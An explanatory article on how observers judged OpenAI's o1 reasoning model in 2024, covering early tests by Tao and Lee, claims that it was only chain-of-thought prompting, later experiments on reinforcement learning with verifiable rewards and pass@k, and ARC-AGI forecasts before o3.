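Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, tried a prototype of o1 on three tasks. The first was a vaguely worded question that required finding a suitable theorem in the literature. o1 identified Cramer's theorem and gave a satisfactory answer, while an earlier GPT had invented the details. The second was a hard problem in complex analysis, which o1 solved after a lot of hints, but without finding the key ideas itself. The third was to start writing a result in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. o1 divided the work sensibly, but its code contained several mistakes.

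Tao compared the second task to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on 15 September. Tao considered earlier models closer to an incompetent student. He thought that with one or two more rounds of improvement and the help of other software tools, models might reach the level of a competent student, at which point they would be of significant use in research.

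People widely repeated Tao's comparison of o1 to a student, both as praise and as an insult. Tao told The Atlantic in October that they had misinterpreted it. In the interview, reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he said he had compared them only as research assistants, for work such as filling in tedious computations. He noted that a student can learn from failure, while o1 sometimes apologised for a mistake and then went back to the same approach. It also started from nothing in each new session.

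Tao's view changed as the models improved. OpenAI Academy's *Terence Tao* reports that at a conference in March 2026 he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics.

In the week after the release, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI reported both large gains and striking failures. He called o1-preview easily the biggest jump in reasoning since the original GPT-4. It solved every text-based puzzle from his earlier articles, and he struggled to invent new ones it couldn't solve. One problem asked for a seating plan for 15 wedding guests at five tables, with a list of who would not sit with whom. After filling three tables, GPT-4o still had three guests who all refused to sit with one another, and only two tables left. It needed to move people it had already seated, but it gave an invalid plan instead. o1 tried different arrangements for 35 seconds and found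 one that worked.

In another test, Lee gave the models a long list of marbles being moved between jars. All of them went through the list line by line, but GPT-4o could keep count for up to about 50 moves and the o1 models for up to 200.

But o1-preview was sometimes worse than GPT-4o. Lee gave both models the opening moves of a chess game in which White had left the queen where a pawn could take it. GPT-4o took the queen. o1-preview said a pawn could capture the piece directly in front of it, which is against the rules, and then recommended capturing a piece that did not exist. Lee suspected GPT-4o was copying patterns from recorded games, while o1 was trying to work out the position and doing it badly.

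Lee also found o1 no better than its rivals at reasoning about language, but its gains evidently extended to some language puzzles. In *OpenAI o1*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter posted their results from running 436 of the New York Times's Connections puzzles, in which the player sorts words into groups with something in common. o1-preview scored 87.1, compared with 26.5 for GPT-4o and 37.8 for the commenter's own special-purpose system, the previous best.

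In the same thread, a programmer described trying o1 on everyday work. It set up a small web service almost perfectly at the first attempt, then misdiagnosed a simple error and wasted time on an explanation that the debugging data had already ruled out. Later it worked out without a hint that a file was too large to send. The programmer considered it an improvement, but not a dramatic advance. OpenAI's own staff said much the same. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that o1 was "absolutely not better at everything". He said it was already better than him at maths, but a worse software engineer.

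### Whether it reasons at all

On the day o1 was released, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the word "thinking". He wrote on X that an AI system processes and runs predictions, as other computer programs do, and that suggesting otherwise was cheap marketing. GZERO Media (2024) raised a similar doubt on 17 September and described such models as very good guessers.

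In a Wall Street Journal profile, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that models can seem to reason when they are only regurgitating what they learned in training. Clark (2024) quotes the profile in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*. A TechCrunch article, *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024), discussed his view alongside o1's "thinking" label. But LeCun was talking about current models in general, and neither Clark nor the TechCrunch article quotes a test of o1.

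Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, repeated that such models were not AGI. He added that o1 seemed to depend heavily on synthetic data, meaning software-generated training examples. Such data may be easier to produce in parts of maths than elsewhere. Lee independently gave a similar explanation for o1's weak results on language. Marcus also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called o1 "still flawed, still limited".

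Whether o1 reasoned depended on the definition of reasoning. Brown used a practical one, in which a reasoning problem is one where it helps to consider more options and think for longer. Sudoku qualifies because a solution is hard to find and easy to check. Naming the capital of Bhutan does not, because thinking for longer won't help someone who doesn't know it. By that definition, OpenAI's charts were direct evidence that o1 reasoned, but they could not show whether it would cope with problems unlike those in its training, which was LeCun's concern.

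### An old idea, or one that a good prompt could match

The idea behind o1 was old, as its enthusiasts agreed, but that was a weak reason for critics to dismiss it. Lee wrote that chain of thought was well known and that the new training process was the breakthrough. Ericsson noted that researchers had already used search at test time on ARC-AGI.

Few named people dismissed o1 outright by claiming that GPT-4o with a good prompt would do as well. The newsletter Avicenna came close, saying that models tend to fix their own mistakes when they reflect on them, and that a loop and a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) could reproduce this in other models. But it also said that o1-preview and o1-mini looked like better models.

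OpenAI's figures already counted against the strong version of the claim. GPT-4o often wrote out steps without being asked, yet it scored far below o1-preview on AIME, even when its final answer was chosen by a vote over 64 attempts. But OpenAI had chosen the prompts, and it had not shown what GPT-4o could do with a carefully designed loop and as many tokens as o1.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread asked whether repeated sampling could explain the test-time chart. Suppose an exam has 100 problems in order of difficulty, and the chance of solving problem i in one attempt is

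p(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(i − h)))

where h is the problem with even odds and k sets how quickly the chance falls. Among the harder problems, each step up in difficulty divides the chance by about exp(k). Ten times more attempts therefore bring about ln(10)/k, or 2.3/k, more problems within reach. Ord's reading of the chart, 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, gives k ≈ 0.077. This is inside the range of 0.05 to 0.1 that the commenter found to match.

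Repeated sampling could have produced the same curve only if the model always recognised its right answers. GPT-4o's small gain from voting suggests that the model could not always do so.

The table sets out the main statements with a result that would count against each.

| Date (2024) | Speaker | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Willison | o1 extends chain-of-thought prompting | o1 doing equally well without its written steps |
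| 12 September | Delangue | AI systems process and do not think | No test score, since the dispute is over a word |
| About 12 September | Marcus | Not AGI, and the gains depend on data that suits some fields | Equal gains where answers are hard to generate and check |
| By 15 September | Tao | Like a mediocre graduate student, without key ideas | o1 finding the key ideas in research problems without hints |
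| Mid-September | Lambert, Interconnects | Test-time compute offers a new way to scale | Gains levelling off after a little more compute |
| By 17 September | Fan, in Ericsson | Reasoning may need fewer parameters and more test-time compute | Small reasoning models staying far behind large ones |
| Week after release | Lee, Understanding AI | Biggest jump in reasoning since GPT-4, thanks to reinforcement learning | The same gains from imitation alone |
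| About 20 September | Valmeekam and colleagues | Different in nature from earlier language models | o1 failing on unfamiliar planning problems as they did |
| Soon after release | Avicenna | A loop and a prompt reproduce o1's self-correction | GPT-4o staying far behind with a good loop and equal compute |
| Soon after release | Brown, Sequoia Capital | The direction matters more than this model | Later models gaining little from more compute |
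| October | LeCun, in Clark | Models regurgitate what they learned in training | Success on problems unlike the training data |

### Why dismissal was reasonable at the time

Outsiders could not inspect how o1 worked. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought, which Willison, who builds software with language models, called a big step backwards. Valmeekam and colleagues complained that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to extract it. The company published a few sample chains but did not disclose the model's size or training algorithm. Lambert was enthusiastic about o1 but described the launch material as mostly marketing.

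Commenters on LessWrong also complained that OpenAI's launch posts switched between the unreleased o1 and the weaker o1-preview and o1-mini, which made the models easy to confuse. A user who had read about the best scores and then tried o1-preview could reasonably be disappointed.

People had a recent reason to be cautious about o1. On 5 September, a week before its release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to write out its thinking and correct itself before answering. He called it the best open model in the world, but independent testers could not reproduce its scores, and he apologised within days. Lambert thought that Reflection-style models looked exactly like GPT-4o with special prompting, and that o1 differed because reinforcement learning had let it explore new ways of solving problems. However, both products were presented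 to the public as models that reflect before they answer.

OpenAI was raising money at a reported valuation of about $150 billion when it released o1, and an analyst told GZERO Media that the release seemed timed to help. Rumours about the project, then called Q*, had included a warning in November 2023 that it could threaten humanity. But o1 was slow, and its gains were hard to notice in ordinary use. Lambert found that it used 225 tokens on a simple question that should have taken 10 or 12. On ARC-AGI, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wei, in a post that Willison quoted, admitted that even scientists would have trouble finding questions that o1 answered well and GPT-4o didn't, and whose answers they could grade.

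These reasons justified doubt about how general the gains were, but they gave much less support to the claim that a prompt could match the maths scores, unless OpenAI's figures were badly wrong.

### Whose reactions survive

These statements can't show what most researchers thought, because there was no survey. They come mainly from people who write newsletters or have large followings, and strong opinions spread more widely than uncertain ones. Some speakers, such as Tao, had early access. Others had a commercial interest: Brown and Wei worked for OpenAI, LeCun for a competitor, and Delangue for a company that hosts open models.

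Much of the argument took place on X, where people can delete their posts, and part of it survives only in quotations and summaries. Some views changed within hours. One LessWrong commenter drew a conclusion about the dangers of o1 from behaviour described in its safety report, then withdrew the conclusion after learning that the testers' prompt had produced that behaviour.

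## Experiments on whether o1 was only chain-of-thought prompting

If o1 was only chain-of-thought prompting, an ordinary model such as GPT-4o should match it when given a good prompt and the same amount of computation per question. Several academic groups ran relevant tests in the autumn of 2024, though nobody ran exactly this comparison.

### What a fair test would hold constant

Compute matters most, because extra compute helps by itself. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) illustrates this with Self-Refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model. If the last answer is better than the first, the criticism may have helped, or seven calls may be better than one. The paper therefore compares such methods with a majority vote over independent attempts. Voting works with any number of attempts, so its accuracy can be measured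 at different amounts of compute, and a method is worth using only if it is more accurate than voting with the same compute.

A fair test would also compare o1 with chain-of-thought prompting on the same underlying model, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Both would need the same outside help, such as a program that checks answers. The problems should be new, so that neither model can recall the answers.

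OpenAI's AIME figures are fairly close to a test with equal compute. GPT-4o scored far lower with a vote over 64 answers than o1-preview did with a single answer. If GPT-4o wrote about 500 tokens per attempt, its 64 attempts came to 32,000 tokens, more than the 25,000 that OpenAI advised programmers to set aside for an o1 request. But voting is only the simplest way to use extra compute.

### GPT-4o with judges, loops and agents

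Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model*, tried more elaborate methods. They used 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, 139 problems from the lowest level of the programming contest USACO, and two language tests, HotpotQA and Collie. HotpotQA questions require combining information from several documents, and Collie tasks require writing text that obeys strict rules, such as a paragraph of three sentences without the word "of". The researchers removed the HotpotQA and Collie questions that most of their comparison models could answer.

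In the best-of-8 method, GPT-4o wrote eight answers and judged which was best. The step-by-step version did this for each part of a problem, with four candidates for each part. For the agent workflow on maths and programming, the researchers used popular custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools.

| Method | AIME | USACO | HotpotQA | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 12% | 5% | 13% | 43% |
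| GPT-4o, best of 8 | 13% | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, best of 4 | 8% | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, Self-Refine, 3 rounds | 9% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, agent workflow | 16% | 22% | 15% | 46% |
| o1-preview | 44% | 45% | 15% | 34% |
| o1-mini | 62% | 12% | 15% | 54% |

On AIME, the best of these methods added 3 points to GPT-4o's score, and o1-preview scored 32 points higher. Memorized exams probably don't explain the lead, since o1-preview did better on the 2024 problems (57%) than on those from the two previous years (about 40%). Other results in the table better support the view that o1 was only chain-of-thought prompting. On programming, the agent workflow scored half as high as o1-preview but beat o1-mini. On HotpotQA, best of 8 slightly beat both o1 models, and on Collie, GPT-4o beat o1-preview without any of these methods.

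The test was unfair to GPT-4o in some respects. Eight answers probably use fewer tokens than one of o1's long chains. Wu and colleagues suspected that Self-Refine scored zero on Collie because the rewritten answers no longer followed the required format. GPT-4o also often wrote the right answer but failed to pick it. When a person chose among four of its answers on HotpotQA, accuracy rose to 33%, while no model used as a judge reached 15%.

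On the Connections puzzles in the *OpenAI o1* thread, o1-preview easily beat the commenter's own system, a multi-turn ensemble of the kind that was supposed to reproduce o1. The ensemble's score of 37.8 did nearly match o1-mini's 42.2.

### Planning problems in disguise

Kambhampati's group tested o1 on PlanBench, a benchmark it had developed in 2022. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems. Each asks for a series of moves that turns one arrangement of three to five blocks into another, and the solutions take 2 to 16 steps. A second set, Mystery Blocksworld, contains the same problems with the familiar names changed. A solver that works from the stated rules should do equally well on both sets, while one that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse on the second.

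GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the plain problems and none of the disguised ones. Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on the plain set, solved 62.6% and 0.8%. o1-preview solved 97.8% and 52.8%. To make sure that o1 hadn't seen the disguise in training, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new disguise out of random strings. o1-preview still solved 37.3%, while earlier models had scored zero.

They had also tried an obvious prompt on GPT-4, telling it how to translate the disguised names back into ordinary ones. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain problems. If it could translate the names and then solve the disguised problems the same way, it should have solved nearly as many of them, but it solved only 10%.

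Could GPT-4o have caught up with more attempts? For every 100 problems, o1-preview cost $42.12 and GPT-4o cost $0.65, so one run of o1-preview paid for about 65 runs of GPT-4o. When the prompt included a worked example, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 600 disguised problems, or 0.83%. Suppose that every problem had this same chance of success and that a perfect checker picked out the successes. Then 65 attempts would solve

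1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁶⁵ ≈ 42%

This rough estimate is based on only five successes, but it favors GPT-4o. The problems surely differ in difficulty, which would lower the figure. o1's tokens also cost about six times as much as GPT-4o's, so 65 runs of GPT-4o would have used many more tokens than o1-preview did. o1-preview solved 53% at the first attempt, without a checker.

o1-preview was still an unreliable planner. It solved 23.6% of 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps, though the early version seemed to have a limit on its reasoning tokens, which may have held it back. When the group changed 100 problems so that no solution existed, o1-preview identified 27 as unsolvable and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. On the random-string version, it also called solvable problems impossible in 11.5% of cases. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems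 in every version, in a fraction of a second each on a personal computer.

One result in the group's longer paper supports the dismissal. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. Valmeekam and colleagues then put GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper ordinary model, in a loop with a program that checked its proposals, for up to 50 rounds. It solved 97% for $2.48. An ordinary model in a loop could therefore match a reasoning model at about the same cost, provided that the loop included an exact checker. The same kind of loop helped o1-preview even more, raising its score on the long Blocksworld problems from 24% to 98% within seven rounds, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from 13% to 44%.

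### Whether o1 still did worse on unlikely text

McCoy and several co-authors showed in 2023 that ordinary language models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where this should not matter. Decoding a shift cipher, for example, means moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words. In autumn 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave o1-preview the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

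o1-preview had less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models did. Those models were much better at common tasks, such as making an acronym from the first letters of a list of words, than at rare variants, such as using the second letters. o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. A gap reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks hard enough for o1-preview to make mistakes. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

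These results count against the idea that o1 was a wholly new kind of system, since it kept a weakness that comes from training on next-word prediction. They don't show whether prompting would have done as well, because McCoy and colleagues measured o1's lead against scores from their 2023 paper and did not match compute.

### Lambert's two accounts of the mechanism

Tests like these looked only at o1's outputs, not at how it produced them. If o1 ran a hidden search and used a built-in evaluator to rate each step, then comparing it with a single chain of thought from GPT-4o would not show what long chains of thought could do by themselves.

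In September Lambert thought that o1 did search. He pointed to its price and to OpenAI's chart of accuracy against test-time compute, which seemed to require a setting that OpenAI could adjust, such as the number of candidates for each step. He also argued in Interconnects that ordinary models stick to their mistakes, and that ratings for future steps would let a model recover. He expected that OpenAI had also used step-level rewards in training, as in its earlier work on checking solutions step by step. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, published the day after o1's release, also guessed that the model applied search or backtracking to its reasoning tokens.

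Lambert argued the opposite in December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He now proposed that o1 wrote one long chain of thought, and that it had learned to do this well through reinforcement learning on final answers. A lecture by the researcher Sasha Rush had persuaded him to consider simpler explanations. He argued that OpenAI could have made its chart without a way to set how much compute the model used, by sampling many answers to each question, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. He also argued that a model could learn to correct itself without a separate judge. When his own team trained a model called Tülu 3 for longer than was useful, with rewards only for outcomes, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

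The second account was still an inference from public statements, and it allowed for some feedback on individual steps. Lambert thought OpenAI used other language models to find where a failed chain had gone wrong and suggest a better next step, which he considered close in spirit to step-level rewards. One reader replied that each sample chain OpenAI had published was visibly a single run of text.

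If Lambert's second account is right, o1 produces text the same way GPT-4o does when asked to think step by step, and "just chain of thought" is a fair description of what o1 does at test time. But GPT-4o wrote chains of thought too, so the difference in their scores must come from training.

### DeepSeek-R1 and training on answers alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and described how it had trained the model. The work appeared in Nature that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The most informative part was an experimental version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had been trained only to predict text, and used no human examples of reasoning. According to the survey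 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover R1), DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for answers that could be verified as correct and for putting its reasoning in the required place.

Training repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward R, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
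3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step is the heart of the method, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula as

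Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose that two answers out of eight are right. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The signs and sizes of these numbers determine how the parameters change. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question teaches the model nothing.

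No part of this loop rates individual steps, searches through a tree or shows the model how to correct itself. R1-Zero still became good at reasoning, but its chains were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer recipe for the main model, meant to fix these problems. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it collected the model's best answers and trained on them along with other material, about 800,000 samples in all. A last round of reinforcement learning was aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

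R1 scored 79.8% on AIME with one attempt per problem, according to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*. That was about 5 points more than OpenAI had reported for o1. R1's training also included supervised stages, so its score does not isolate the effect of verifiable rewards. Open models that other groups trained from a base model, as R1-Zero was, provide cleaner evidence. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested two of these on AIME 2024 and found a gain of nearly 30 points on a single attempt.

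DeepSeek's results show that o1's behaviour didn't require search at test time or rewards for each step. Lambert's simpler account could therefore explain o1, although the results don't prove that OpenAI trained it this way.

### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues then raised the number of attempts per problem to tens or hundreds, and the base models caught up with the trained ones and often passed them. This happened with both models that had gained so much on AIME.

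A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, the model solves A on 80% of attempts and never solves B. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

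On a normal test, the trained model looks nearly seven times better than the base model. But it cannot solve any new problems, and it can no longer solve one that the base model could. Pass@k at a large k measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it does.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models from two families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on maths, programming and questions about images. In one experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that are mostly easier:

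| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training raised single-attempt accuracy a great deal, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in repeated attempts stayed about level or fell. The fall was small in the first 150 training steps, and on MATH500 the share rose slightly, so the claim that training narrows a model's range depends on how long the training lasts. The evidence is clearer that training did not greatly expand that range. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

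The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. For the two AIME problems they examined, the answers looked like ones the base model would often have written. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of it. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's chains of thought, did raise the whole curve, presumably because the stronger model supplied reasoning that the small one lacked.

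The Qwen model's improvement from 10% to 69% is available only to a user with a perfect checker, who can pick the right answer out of 256. Training moved part of that ability into the first answer, so users could benefit without a checker. The result therefore supports the claim that o1 was nothing new less than it first appears to.

### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Wen and colleagues objected in June 2025 that pass@k counts lucky answers. This is a serious problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right number at least once. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model on AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

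They also explained why rewards for answers should improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of chains with correct reasoning, α the chance that such a chain reaches the right answer, and β the chance that a faulty one does. In a large group, a chain with correct reasoning gets an average score of

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

which is positive whenever good reasoning succeeds more often than bad. A faulty chain gets a negative average score. The model is pushed towards sound reasoning even though nobody checks it. But the argument needs some correct chains in the group to begin with, so it doesn't show that training can solve a problem whose solution the base model never finds.

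The measurement is also open to some doubt, because a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family judged the reasoning and might give higher marks to chains written in the style of a trained reasoning model, although Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem of guessing and read some chains themselves. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that a base model solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution, as did five out of six on AIME. They also removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess, and the base model still caught up on the remaining 18. Guessing can explain some of the base models' success, but these checks suggest that it does not explain all of it. Programming results support this, since code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

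Two other papers support the view that models mostly had the ability before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in maths from training on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model any new mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training but solved after it. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and its first attempt was right 23.5% of the time on average. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning to format answers. Longer training modestly improved the reasoning.

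Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why training can make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve. The base model solves problem B in the example above 2% of the time, so a group of eight attempts contains a right answer only 15% of the time. Otherwise B gives no signal, while training on other problems keeps changing the model, which can stop producing the rare good chain before it ever earns a reward. Zhou's remedy is to hold the model close to its original behaviour on problems of this kind. In tests with three random seeds, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems within reach, compared with ordinary GRPO. So at least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is a fault of the training method and can be reduced.

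All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than a large company can afford. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about o1, and weaker still about its successors.

### The part of the dismissal that survives

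The prediction that a well-prompted GPT-4o would match o1 at equal compute was wrong for competition maths and probably wrong for disguised planning problems. No test matched compute, prompts and base model together, but the gap on AIME was so large that a better prompt is very unlikely to have closed it. The prediction was right where software could check each attempt exactly, as in calendar scheduling, and on a few language tasks where o1 had little or no advantage to begin with.

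A weaker claim has much better support. o1 probably wrote an ordinary chain of thought, one token after another, and much of the ability it showed may already have existed in the model OpenAI started from. Someone who believed this in September 2024 could still have had good reason to be impressed, because a model that solves a problem nearly every time can be trusted far more than one that solves it once in 50 tries, even if both have the same underlying knowledge. On this view, o1's training mattered because it brought out ability that prompts had failed to reach. Training can also leave much of that ability unreached. On the hardest of Yue and colleagues' maths tests, the first answers of the trained model they tested still missed most of what the base model could sometimes do.

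## How long ARC-AGI was expected to last and what o3 scored on it

o1's biggest gains came in competition maths, where a model can practise on thousands of similar problems. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to make that kind of practice useless, because every puzzle follows a different rule. o1-preview did poorly on it in September 2024. In December o3-preview passed 85%, the target that Chollet and Mike Knoop had set for the ARC Prize contest. Did this prove them wrong about how long the benchmark would last? They had made several predictions, and o3 contradicted some of them much more clearly than others.

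### The puzzles and the prize

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, divide the benchmark's 1,000 tasks into four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Teaching programs the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Letting researchers test their own programs |
| Semi-private | 100, harder | Testing commercial models that run on their developers' servers |
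| Private | 100, harder | Scoring the official contest |

Each task has two or more example pairs of grids, typically about three. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten values. The solver gets two attempts at each output. Chollet assumed that solvers would need only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object, which children typically have by the age of four.

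Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all 100. Chollet estimated that the average person would score about 85%, which became the target for the prize. This estimate is uncertain. Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, doubted that the online workers who took the test were typical. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, notes that the estimate used parts of the training set, which is easier.

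The grand prize was $500,000 at the launch and later rose to $600,000. To win it, a team had to publish its code, and its program had to solve 85% of the private tasks within 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task. The program had to run on a single P100 (an old graphics chip) with no internet connection. Models such as GPT-4o and o1 could not enter because they run only on their developers' servers.

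In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, recorded about two weeks after the launch, Knoop explained why the prize limited compute and banned internet access. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. With unlimited compute, a program could try every possible rule, whereas Knoop said people solve the puzzles by considering perhaps three to five rules and checking them. The internet ban kept the private tasks from leaking.

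Commercial models had a separate leaderboard with no grand prize. Entrants could spend up to $10,000 on 500 tasks (the 400 public evaluation tasks and the 100 semi-private ones). Chollet and colleagues estimated that this budget allowed about 1,000 times as much compute as the main contest did.

### What Chollet and Knoop expected

Patel began the June 2024 interview by asking why the biggest language model in a year's time wouldn't master the benchmark. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% in a year, but he didn't rule it out. He said it would matter how a model did it, because a developer could train one on millions or billions of similar puzzles until some overlapped with the test, which Chollet would still call memorisation.

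Patel later asked whether a score of 80% within a year would mean AI was on track for AGI. Chollet replied, "Quite possibly, yes," provided that nobody had trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of a model adapting to something truly new.

Patel also gave a reason to expect scores to rise suddenly. On other benchmarks, models had gone from solving a problem one time in 1,000 to one in 100 and then one in 10, and soon afterwards they solved nearly everything. He asked why ARC-AGI would be different. Chollet said this was an empirical question and they would see.

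Knoop was more definite, and expected ARC-AGI to take years to solve. He planned to run the contest every year until someone reached 85%. He quoted a saying from an early statistician at Zapier, the software company he co-founded: "the longer it takes, the longer it takes." He told Sequoia Capital that he had started the year expecting the grand prize to take at least three or four years. He thought a score of 50% was quite likely by the end of the contest in November, but 85% would surprise him. He also doubted that language models "in their exact form" would be the solution, but thought they might be part of it.

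The forecast for November was accurate. A team called MindsAI reached 55.5% on the private tasks, and nobody won the grand prize. The longer forecast was less pessimistic than past progress might have suggested. The top contest score had risen 13 points in about four years, from 20% in 2020 to 33% at the start of 2024. At that rate, getting from 33% to 85% would have taken another 16 years.

In a talk on 24 October, Chollet predicted that "within a few years, we're going to crack ARC-AGI" (Knoop and Chollet, 2024, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*). He expected the solution to combine deep learning with a search through possible programs. In the same talk, Knoop said that it would come from an outsider, not "a commercial lab training massive models". He believed that a model with 7 billion parameters and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could be enough.

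These October statements are better evidence of what the two men expected than anything Chollet said in mid-December. He already knew the o3 result by then but wasn't allowed to reveal it, according to the notes to *Francois Chollet - ARC reflections*, an interview recorded at that month's NeurIPS conference.

### How they read o1-preview's score

Their view of reasoning models came from a test they ran within a day of o1's release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these scores, all with the same basic prompt:

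| Model | Semi-private | Public evaluation | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

o1-preview beat GPT-4o clearly, but it was only about level with Claude on the public tasks and took over ten times as long. This was a much smaller lead than it had on AIME. ARC Prize explained the difference by saying that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It would do well where it could reuse a familiar pattern of reasoning, but such systems "will still struggle" with problems that call for a new one.

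The post acknowledged that writing out intermediate steps lets a model combine pieces it has learned, and so adapt better to new problems. In October Knoop went further and called o1 the biggest real improvement in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2, but he still listed it among the approaches that could not beat ARC-AGI.

Ryan Greenblatt had applied more test-time compute to ARC-AGI by sampling thousands of programs per task, and his method showed log-linear scaling, much like OpenAI's AIME chart. ARC Prize had estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per task, which was impractical. The estimate assumed that the quality of each attempt would stay the same, but OpenAI could also improve each attempt through further training. o3-preview needed only six attempts per task to score 75.7%.

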